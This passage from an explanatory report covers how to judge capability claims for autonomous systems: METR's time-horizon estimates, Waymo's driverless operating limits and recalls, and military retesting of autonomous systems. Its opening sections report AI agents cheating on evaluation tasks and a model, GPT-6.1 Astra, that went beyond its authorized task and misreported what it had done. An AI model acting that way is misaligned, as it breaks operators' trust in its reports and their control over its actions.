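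| Run discarded | 4 of 7, or 57% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | 7 of 10, or 70% | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts runs in which a model cheats as failures. Discarding those runs or counting them as successes gives two other figures, but METR considers none of the three a robust measurement of this model. Discarding the runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong agent. It also probably overstates the model's ability, if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't otherwise solve. Counting the runs as successes gives an estimate far beyond the longest tasks in the suite.

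An operator who needs the work done within the rules should start from 11.3 hours, because an agent that copies the answer has not done the job. This figure could underestimate what the model would achieve if cheating were impossible, since it might then honestly solve some of the tasks it cheated on. METR also believes that the wording of the task and of the scaffold's instructions can affect how often a model cheats. An operator who uses different instructions could therefore see a different rate of cheating, and would need to inspect the agent's methods as well as its results to measure it.

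METR had no usable time-horizon estimate, so it relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Those scores came from OpenAI, which made the conclusion less independent than METR's own tests. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the report before publication. METR says it understood this review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

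OpenAI's own tests of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, directly examined the limits on an agent's actions. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the company said in late September 2026 that it had dropped the model's planned October release. The model sometimes went beyond its authorized task without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to stop trying when a task gets hard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and the risk of unauthorized actions. Greater persistence would probably lengthen a model's time horizon, so a longer horizon is not evidence that an agent will stay within its permissions.

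### Does the horizon predict success on other work?

Most organizations want to know how well an agent will do the organization's own work rather than METR's tasks. There is some evidence that the horizon reflects a general ability. In 2025, METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though the horizons differed greatly. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* criticizes the horizon but also supports it by reporting that, among the models METR has tested, a doubling of the 80 per cent horizon goes with about five extra points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

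Records of real work provide a more direct check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its own researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for four- to eight-hour tasks. As on METR's tasks, agents succeeded less often on longer tasks, and newer agents did better.

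Drawing METR's type of curve through these results, with each range represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives a 50 per cent horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, with possible acceleration since 2024, so the pace at OpenAI was similar. But even in October, the horizon was only about a fifth of the 11.3 hours that METR had estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

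Part of this gap may come from the unit of measurement. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the relevant field can be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. A task that takes METR's contractors 11 hours might therefore take an OpenAI researcher two hours.

Naam's main objection concerns the 80 per cent horizon. He puts it at about 9 minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figures for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The horizons he derives from the Epoch index are 41 and 33 times as long, and a tenfold difference in speed cannot explain gaps that large. Those longer horizons are extrapolations, so the multiples are uncertain. But the curves through OpenAI's two sets of figures also suggest that reliability improved slowly. They give an 80 per cent horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October,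 though both values are far below the two-hour tasks they come from. The 50 per cent horizon more than doubled that year, but an organization that needs eight successes in ten may have gained little.

All these success rates are OpenAI's own estimates. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

The kind of work made more difference to success than its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent that involved launching one, and 25 per cent that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. In October, success rates for the two ranges of task length differed by only 11 percentage points. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists success rates for broader categories from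 the same data, from 69 per cent for communication to 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. Some of these differences may reflect length, since checking on a training run is presumably quicker than writing new software.

METR itself cautions that the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real jobs. None of the tasks requires an agent to coordinate with others, few require it to economize on a scarce resource, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That may be right for whole occupations, but an operator choosing between two coding agents still learns something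 from a large difference in their horizons.

The November tasks test some of what the older suite left out. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026), a January note by one of the original study's main authors, had already warned that people overstate the horizon's precision and draw conclusions the evidence does not fully support.

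An operator can test with modest effort whether a published curve fits her own work. Suppose the curve gives an agent a 63 per cent chance of success on two-hour tasks. She picks 20 finished jobs at random from those that would take a capable newcomer about two hours, gives the agent the original instructions, and has a colleague judge the results by the usual standard. If the curve applies, she should expect about 12 or 13 successes. An agent with a true success rate of 63 per cent would manage eight or fewer only about three times in a hundred, so if she sees a result that low, she should stop using the curve to plan this kind of work.

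## A driverless taxi fleet and its permitted operating conditions

An operator can try a coding agent on finished jobs, where a failure does little harm. A driverless taxi company can also test a great deal in advance, but its cars still meet some situations for the first time on public roads, among people who never agreed to take part in a test. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States and was providing more than half a million trips a week in November 2026. Over the previous twelve months, the company and its regulators had several times widened and narrowed the conditions in which its cars could drive.

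### The operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated driving system is the set of conditions in which its developers designed it to work. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to Waymo, defines the ODD to include limits on environment, geography and time of day, as well as road or traffic features that must be present or absent. This definition follows J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation from the engineering association SAE International.

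In Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to a California regulator, the company describes its ODD for that state:

| Element | Conditions for driverless service |
|---|---|
| Roads | All types, including freeways, city streets, rural roads and car parks |
| Speed | All speed limits |
| Weather | All rain and fog, but no widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Time | Day and night |
| Area | A mapped part of Northern and Southern California, enlarged in November 2025 |

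If a car meets conditions outside its limits, its software should bring it to a "minimal risk condition", for example by pulling over in a safe place.

This list covers only the conditions of a capability claim, not the success rate or the standard of success. It also describes settings rather than events. A stopped school bus, a closed lane or a dead traffic light can appear on any permitted road in any permitted weather, so a car can fail badly without leaving its operational design domain (ODD). Task-based certification, an approach from military testing, starts from the task instead.

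Waymo also sets its own operating parameters within the ODD, and it can change them for some or all of its cars at any time. The cars may therefore have much tighter limits on a stormy day than the permit requires.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

In California, the manufacturer proposes the ODD and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves it. When the California DMV (2021) issued Waymo's first deployment permit, it explained that a testing permit lets a company try out its technology on public roads, while a deployment permit lets it offer the technology commercially. Waymo also needs authorization from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers.

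At the national level, NHTSA investigates defects and oversees recalls. Waymo owns all its cars, so in a recall it usually installs new software and files a report. A second federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates incidents and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them.

Under rules that California approved in 2026, a manufacturer must test its cars with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for a deployment permit. According to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, each phase requires 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles, and the manufacturer must also submit a structured safety case covering hardware, software and operations.

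A large fleet can drive 50,000 miles quickly. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) puts Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week, which is 50,000 miles in a little over four hours. A test fleet could also drive that distance without meeting a construction zone, so the safety case has to show which situations the cars encountered.

### Freeways: from test drives to a ban

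UA.News' *California bans Waymo from freeway trips*, based on a report by *The Verge*, says Waymo had begun testing on California freeways by August 2024. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists most of the later steps.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March to May 2025 | The DMV and then the utilities commission approve operating conditions that include freeways |
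| November 2025 | Waymo opens freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix |
| May 2026 | Waymo adds Miami, then suspends freeway rides because of problems in construction zones |
| June 2026 | Waymo recalls nearly 3,900 cars |
| July 2026 | Freeway rides resume |
| September 2026 | Waymo adds Austin |
| 11 November 2026 | The DMV bans Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways |

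The regulators gave their approval months before the first public rides, so Waymo chose when to start. In its filing, Waymo mentions "a thorough validation process" before driverless service in any new area, but does not specify how much of this takes place in simulation or what result counts as a pass. An outsider therefore cannot judge how strong the evidence was.

The May suspension was also Waymo's own decision. The June recall concerned software that could let a car enter a closed construction zone and continue at speed. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo described more than a dozen such incidents to NHTSA. The company restricted freeway driving until a remedy was ready.

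The remedy did not solve the problem. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco on 5 November. The next day, another car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The DMV called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents followed corrective action for similar ones in May.

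The ban covers only California, but Waymo suspended freeway rides in all five of its freeway markets. That was sensible, because a fault in the common software would also affect cars outside California. Waymo can return to California's freeways once it shows the DMV that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Meanwhile, it continues to test on freeways elsewhere with trained specialists behind the wheel.

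### Stopped school buses

In Texas, a driver must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and stay stopped. In September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but began moving again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' movements, and with the new predictions it sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way, so the car drove on. Because the cause was an interaction between an old feature and a new one, a review of changes to the school-bus rules alone could have missed it.

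Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. On the same date, a car in Atlanta drove around the front of a bus, near children who were getting off, as a television report showed. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of no collisions related to the fault.

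Early evidence on whether the fix worked is hard to interpret. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter of 20 November from the city's school district, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. But the last cars did not receive the update until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars running the old software. NHTSA asked Waymo for the software version in each incident, which is needed to settle this.

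*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district's count had risen to 23 by late January. If schools were open for six of the nine weeks in between, the earlier pace would have produced nine more violations instead of four. At an unchanged rate, the Poisson probability of four or fewer is about 1 in 18. This is modest evidence of improvement, and a change in the number of Waymo cars near schools could also explain part of the slowdown.

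One of the later violations, in Austin on 12 January, had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of it. The car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. Correcting the August software would not have prevented this violation, so a capability claim for the fleet has to cover the remote staff and the information on their screens.

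In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after the update. Violations therefore continued, but the update may still have reduced their rate. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while nearly a year has passed since then. If the taxis encountered school buses equally often on school days in both periods, most incidents could fall in the later one even if the violation rate had dropped by three quarters. Outsiders cannot calculate the rate because the total is redacted, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post on the agency's filing.

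Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but citations undercount violations. For example, the first case in Waymo's recall report did not lead to a citation.

### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports Waymo's explanation that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests delayed the answers. Cars waited at junctions with their hazard lights flashing and added to the congestion.

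In an invented example, 30 assistants each take a minute to answer a question. If 300 cars reach dark traffic signals in the same minute, the last one waits ten minutes for its answer. The cars may be as good at crossing junctions as on any other day, but the claim that they can handle a dark signal depends on an assistant being available.

Waymo received the first signs of trouble from outside the company as well as from its own fleet. Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes text messages from the city's mayor to Waymo's chief executive. At 4 p.m. Waymo was still telling reporters that it was serving the city. At 5.46 p.m. the mayor wrote that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. and resumed it a day later.

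Waymo later said its confirmation process dated from early deployment. In its January filing, it described a team that prepares for emergencies through exercises and reviews of real events, and said it was exploring closer coordination with local emergency managers. These measures are plausible but are not evidence that the fleet could cope with another outage. Stronger evidence would come from a drill in which hundreds of cars, real or simulated, request help at once and Waymo records how long each one waits. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, went further, calling on regulators to require proof that the fleet could handle an earthquake.

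California's 2026 rules require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A car waiting for a remote assistant may be unable to comply, so compliance also depends on the company having enough staff.

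### Rain and floods

Waymo's ODD in California includes all rain, but heavy rain can flood a street. In May, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. It had already tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy. Later that month it suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, as SFist (2026) reported.

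Flooded streets are harder to exclude than freeways. A freeway has a fixed place on the map, while the depth of water on a street depends on drainage as well as rainfall. If Waymo stops the service whenever heavy rain is forecast, it loses many trips that the cars could have completed. If it waits for reports of flooding, some cars will already be on flooded streets. In November 2026, several cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams before Waymo paused the service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets*).

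### A good average with a specific weakness

Waymo's overall crash record is good. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) cites company figures showing 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers have in the same cities. It also reports that two independent analyses support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer.

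These figures don't rule out a serious fault around school buses, because such encounters make up a tiny part of the driving. Waymo's chief safety officer says there are thousands a week. Suppose there are 4,000 in a week, each lasting a twentieth of a mile. That is 200 of the two million miles driven that week, or one mile in 10,000. If the risk of a crash on those miles were 100 times the normal risk, the overall crash rate would rise by only about 1 per cent. The known violations added nothing to the crash statistics, since none led to a collision.

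The average also depends on where the cars drive. Waymo's published comparison uses human crash rates on surface streets, so it provides little evidence about freeway construction zones. The number of crashes can also rise while the rate falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, although its analysis of federal data found fewer crashes per million miles.

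*Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports Waymo's view that it is safer than human drivers around school buses. That may be true. School Transportation News reports a little over 7,000 illegal passes by all drivers in the Austin district, compared with two dozen by Waymo. But there are far more human drivers, so a fair comparison requires the number of violations per encounter for both. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had met a stopped school bus. The answer would allow Waymo's rate to be calculated, but the rate for human drivers would still be needed.

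In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the street near a school, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that according to its model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison starts when the child appeared, but a cautious driver who saw children and double-parked cars might already have slowed down. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools.

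### The rule of three

Suppose Waymo's cars pass 1,000 stopped school buses without a violation after a software update. The true violation rate could still be above zero. If every encounter has the same independent chance $p$ of a violation, the probability of $n$ encounters without one is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

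The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column of the table applies each bound to the invented total of 4,000 encounters a week.

| Encounters without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Violations per week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 118 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 12 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.2 |
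| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.12 |

So after 1,000 encounters, the evidence is still compatible with a dozen violations a week. If a fault causes a violation in one encounter in 1,000, a run of 1,000 tests would fail to reveal it more than a third of the time.

The calculation assumes that the company detects every violation. If it detects only half, the bound for 1,000 encounters doubles to about 0.6 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the encounters are independent. A thousand passes of the same few buses on the same sunny streets provide much less evidence than a thousand varied ones. On the day of the power failure, the delays at different junctions had a common cause, so 7,000 successful crossings on one day could not rule out a large number of failures on another.

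A software change weakens the inference because the earlier encounters tested a different version. Suppose a fleet has 100,000 violation-free encounters with the old software and 200 with the new. The upper bound on the violation rate is 0.003 per cent for the old version but about 1.5 per cent for the new one. Engineers can use the older evidence if they have good reason to think that the change doesn't affect how the software behaves around school buses. The August 2025 release shows how easily they can be wrong about this. Waymo's fleet had passed 100 million miles the month before, but nearly all of those miles were driven with earlier software.

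In a new city, bus lights, road layouts and traffic laws may differ. Waymo reports that its technology is "highly transferable", and much of what the cars have learned about buses probably carries over. But if only 10 of the 1,000 encounters were in the new city, those 10 alone give an upper bound of 26 per cent. The same applies to any other condition that is rare in the sample, such as darkness or heavy rain.

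The rule could also make the conditions for lifting a restriction more precise. If the DMV wanted 95 per cent confidence that Waymo's cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closed construction zones they encounter, it could require about 3,000 varied encounters, all with the final software, in which no car enters a zone. If a car entered even one, Waymo would have to do more testing.

### Who bears the cost of discovery

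Large fleets collect this evidence quickly. At 4,000 encounters a week, Waymo would reach 1,000 in just over one school day. Every car can also receive the same correction, whereas a fine improves only the driver who learns from it. All the affected cars had the school-bus update eight weeks after the first known violation. Some combinations of events are so rare or unexpected that no test programme would include them. If the cars do injure fewer people than human drivers, keeping them off the road until every fault is gone would lead to injuries they could have prevented.

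The Austin school district objected that Waymo was endangering students while it worked on a fix. In one recorded violation, a car passed a bus while a child who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Passengers choose to ride in a driverless car and Waymo earns money from the trip, but the children at the bus stop are exposed to a risk they didn't choose. A low average injury rate doesn't answer this objection, because the people who benefit are not necessarily the people exposed to the fault.

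The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5.20 to 9.30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. No finite number of tests can provide that guarantee. Waymo declined because it considered its updates sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The following year, it restricted freeway driving and tightened its weather limits while it worked on those faults. Waymo may have responded differently partly for commercial reasons, since the district's request would have closed the service for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. But the January violations showed that its confidence in the updates was premature.

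A less drastic restriction would have been to put safety drivers in the cars that operated near schools during those hours, as Waymo later did for its freeway tests. If these cars had met 100 stopped buses a day, they would have had 3,000 encounters in six school weeks. If none of those encounters had led to a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate would have been 0.1 per cent. The safety driver could have braked if a car had started to pull away too early.

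## Military testing of autonomous systems whose missions change

Waymo could take its cars off the freeways while it worked on a fault, but a military commander may have nothing else to send, and the enemy will look for conditions in which the commander's machines fail. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives two examples of an unchanged machine with a new mission that its old test results don't cover. In one, an autonomous surveillance aircraft built for a minor conflict navigates by GPS, but commanders now need it in a major conflict where it cannot receive GPS. In the other, a ground vehicle built for clearly marked American roads has to drive in the United Kingdom, where traffic keeps to the left, or on roads without markings.

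Operators often adapt conventional weapons to new uses. Engineers designed the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, to destroy buildings and other fixed targets, but aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. An autonomous system has no crew to invent and practise a new technique, so the department expects testers to show whether it can do the new job.

The guidebook is mainly advice for government teams on developmental testing, which is done while engineers are still building and improving a system. Operational testing checks whether a system works for its intended users in realistic conditions. The advice is not binding, and the department does not claim that the guidebook's methods are enough to guarantee success.

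### Why a test can be only a snapshot

Some systems keep learning after they enter service. The Department of Defense describes a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. Its operators might hardly notice until a mission required it to cross a ploughed field or a dirt track. Test results for such a system describe the software only as it was on the day of the test.

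Suppose the vehicle adapts once a week, and each adaptation has an independent 2 per cent chance of spoiling something the testers had approved. The chance of this happening at least once in 26 weeks is 1 − 0.98²⁶, or about 41 per cent. If several vehicles learn separately, they also diverge, so retesting one provides less information about the rest.

A learning system can also lose old skills, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. After months of routine patrols, it may have overwritten what it learned in training about rare emergencies. Its average performance could improve at the same time, so testers need to retest it on a fixed set of rare situations as well as track the average.

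Developers could avoid most of this by freezing the software during missions and testing each new version before release. But then the vehicle couldn't adapt during a battle, and adapting is one of the main reasons for letting it learn. The department says such systems are not yet widespread.

### Preparing the aircraft for flights without GPS

The Department of Defense recommends six test methods for missions that change, including runtime assurance and post-acceptance testing. The six don't include continuous testing, boundary testing or task-based certification, though all three would help with the surveillance aircraft. The department describes each method separately, so the following example uses invented numbers to show one way to combine the five named here.

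Without GPS, the aircraft estimates its position from its motion sensors. The error grows by an average of 10 metres a minute, with a standard deviation of 2 metres a minute between flights. In clear weather, the aircraft corrects the error by recognizing landmarks with its camera, but it can't do this above cloud. The competency standard is to stay within 200 metres of the planned route.

*Continuous testing* means repeating tests throughout a system's life, especially after changes to its software or surroundings. If the engineers had always included a loss of GPS in these tests, they would already know something about the new mission when the order arrived. The department warns that contracts and current policy do not always support continuous testing. It also says it may be optimistic to assume that the manufacturer's tests, government tests and operator training can be combined efficiently.

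The engineers next need to find out where the aircraft starts to fail. They can't simulate everything. Ten factors such as wind, cloud and terrain, with ten levels each, make 10 billion combinations, and at one simulated flight per second these would take more than 300 years. *Boundary testing* uses software to concentrate the simulations where the results change quickly. For flights above cloud, it would find this pattern:

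| Time without GPS | Flights within 200 metres of the route |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Almost 100% |
| 15 minutes | 95% |
| 20 minutes | 50% |
| 25 minutes | 16% |
| 30 minutes | 5% |

The software can find the outage length at which success drops, to the nearest minute in a 64-minute range, by halving the range six times. With 50 simulated flights at each step, this takes 300 flights, compared with 3,200 for testing every minute. The method works only if success keeps falling as the outage gets longer. If the aircraft had a fault that appeared between minutes 3 and 5 of an outage and then cleared, halving the range would probably miss it.

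The result also depends on the simulator's accuracy. If real errors are 20 per cent larger than simulated ones, the success rate at 15 minutes falls from 95 per cent to 71. At 10 minutes it is still almost 100 per cent, so the engineers propose a 10-minute limit and check it with live flights. Fifty-nine flights without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence in a success rate of at least 95 per cent, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

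### Certifying one task at a time

In *task-based certification*, testers approve a system for particular tasks as it proves itself, much as a trainee pilot earns one qualification after another. The Department of Defense presents it as an alternative to checking a long list of separate requirements. Evaluators define measures such as accuracy, completion time and safety, and withhold approval for tasks without enough evidence. The surveillance aircraft might receive these decisions:

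| Task | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance with GPS | Earlier trials | Certified |
| Up to 10 minutes without GPS, above cloud | 59 live flights, no failures | Certified |
| A whole flight without GPS, over land in clear weather | Simulation only | Withheld until live flights |
| A whole flight without GPS, above cloud | Most simulated flights fail after 20 minutes | Withheld |

A commander learns more from this table than from a statement that the aircraft has "passed" its tests. It also lets her use the aircraft with GPS while the other work continues. But the usefulness of the certificates depends on how well the testers choose the tasks. For example, the camera has no landmarks over the sea, even in clear weather. If the testers had left "over land" out of the third row, a crew could think that a later certificate for that task covered a flight over the sea.

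*Runtime assurance* enforces these limits in the air. The department describes it as a wrapper around the autonomous software, with fixed rules and the authority to take over. On this aircraft it would measure the time since the last GPS signal and turn the aircraft round before the limit. If getting back to an area with GPS takes up to four minutes, it has to turn the aircraft round six minutes after the last signal. The monitors on the ground robots triggered a new forecast when something looked wrong, but an aircraft above cloud gets further off course while it waits for one.

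The monitor needs testing too. A simple timer would fail if the enemy transmitted a false GPS signal, because the aircraft would appear to have good reception. The monitor would have to compare GPS with the motion sensors, and engineers would have to decide how large a disagreement is suspicious. The department calls it a significant challenge to define a safety boundary that depends on many quantities at once.

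### What should trigger a retest

*Post-acceptance testing* continues after the armed forces have accepted the system. It combines records from real missions, regular exercises and "red teams" that try to make the system fail. It costs money, can disrupt operations and produces data that would be useful to an enemy.

The surveillance aircraft can measure its own drift in service by comparing its estimated position with its true position when GPS returns. If the true average drift were still 10 metres a minute, the average over 16 outages would exceed 11 only about 2 per cent of the time, so a result above 11 gives the operator good reason to investigate. If the true average had risen to 12, with a proportionally wider spread, this check would detect the change about 95 per cent of the time. At 12 metres a minute, the aircraft is only about 120 metres off course after ten minutes, so the operator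 could learn that the certificate was out of date before any mission failed.

Other events should trigger a retest at once:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Engineers change the navigation software | Suspend the 10-minute certificate and repeat the simulations and a set of live flights |
| Engineers change how the aircraft stores photographs | Run limited tests, if the code is isolated from navigation |
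| The enemy begins sending false GPS signals | Suspend flights in the area and search for the new boundary |
| Technicians replace the motion sensors with another model | Measure the drift again |
| Runtime assurance turns back far more flights than expected | Check for longer jamming or a faulty monitor |

The second row relies on *code isolation*, which keeps critical and non-critical software apart so that a harmless change doesn't require a full retest. The Department of Defense expects this to speed up most updates. But the engineers have to be right about what is isolated. Waymo's August 2025 update changed how its cars predicted other road users' movements, and also affected their behavior at school buses.

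### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a change

Some retesting is compulsory for weapons. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers semi-autonomous weapons and those that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must approve the autonomous weapons it covers before formal development and again before they enter service. The Department of Defense reproduces the testing rules as they stood in September 2025.

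After initial operational testing, any change to the system must undergo "appropriate" verification and testing to ensure critical safety features still work. Testers use automated tools where feasible and look for new operating states, which are modes such as searching, tracking or returning to base. Each new or revised state gets additional tests of its own, as directed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. A change to the rules for moving from one state to another may require new operational tests of the whole system.

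If the surveillance aircraft carried weapons that it could fire by itself, navigation by camera would probably count as a new operating state. A new rule for switching between GPS and the camera would change the transitions between states, even if both modes had passed their tests separately. It is sensible to distinguish states from transitions because an aircraft may navigate well in either mode and still switch at the wrong moment.

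The directive also requires the military service that owns the weapon to arrange monitoring to identify when a change in the weapon's design or operating environment calls for more testing. The tests must provide enough confidence that the weapon will avoid unintended engagements and resist interference. A change in the environment, such as jamming, could therefore require a retest even if the software has not changed.

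The rules leave a lot to judgement because they don't set a required number of tests, a minimum success rate or a deadline. They also focus on safety, so a commander needs a separate check for an update that endangers nobody but makes the weapon miss more of its intended targets. The directive doesn't cover unarmed surveillance aircraft, though the department recommends applying the same principles to all autonomous systems.

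A newer instruction covers how developers make software changes. Since 8 September 2026, a human has had to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must also record which AI models and versions they used to write or test the code. These records should make later faults easier to trace, but reviewing code does not replace repeating flight tests.

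### Growth curves and their limits

While engineers are finding and correcting faults, a success rate averaged over all the tests is out of date. A *performance growth curve* estimates how reliable the system has become by now. One common form is

$$N(t)=\lambda t^{\beta},$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of failures in the first $t$ hours of testing, $\lambda$ sets the scale and $\beta$ describes the trend. If $\beta$ is below 1, failures are becoming rarer. At 1 their rate is constant, and above 1 it is rising.

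Suppose the surveillance aircraft has 20 failures in its first 100 hours and 30 by 200 hours. Then

$$\beta=\frac{\ln(30/20)}{\ln(200/100)}\approx 0.58.$$

The current failure rate is the slope of the curve:

$$\frac{dN}{dt}=\frac{\beta N(t)}{t}\approx\frac{0.58\times 30}{200}\approx 0.088\text{ failures per hour}.$$

The current mean time between failures is therefore about 11 hours. Dividing 200 hours by 30 failures gives only 6.7 hours, because it counts failures from early faults that the engineers have since corrected. If the trend continued, the aircraft would have 45 failures by 400 hours and a mean time between failures of about 15 hours. The mean time would reach 20 hours after about 775 hours of testing. This projection helps a manager decide whether the aircraft can be ready on time.

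The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If the failure rate had never changed, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that 10 or fewer of the 30 failures fell in the second 100 hours. The fit can't confirm that the formula is right, because a curve with two adjustable numbers will pass through any two points.

The curve also applies only to the conditions of the tests. The aircraft had GPS for all 200 hours, so faults in navigation by camera had no chance to appear and be corrected. If the aircraft now flies 50 hours where GPS is jammed and fails every four hours on average, it will have 12 or 13 failures, while the curve predicts about four. The engineers may have to start a new curve for jammed flights, although their evidence on engine failures probably still applies.

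A change in conditions can also make a system seem to improve more than it did. If the first 100 hours were windy and the next 100 were calm, some of the apparent improvement came from the weather. The Department of Defense warns that most of these models ignore environmental changes. It suggests plotting measures such as major failures, minor failures, loss of control and incorrect decisions. Separate curves would keep a drop in minor failures from hiding a rise in dangerous ones.

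### Evidence from practice

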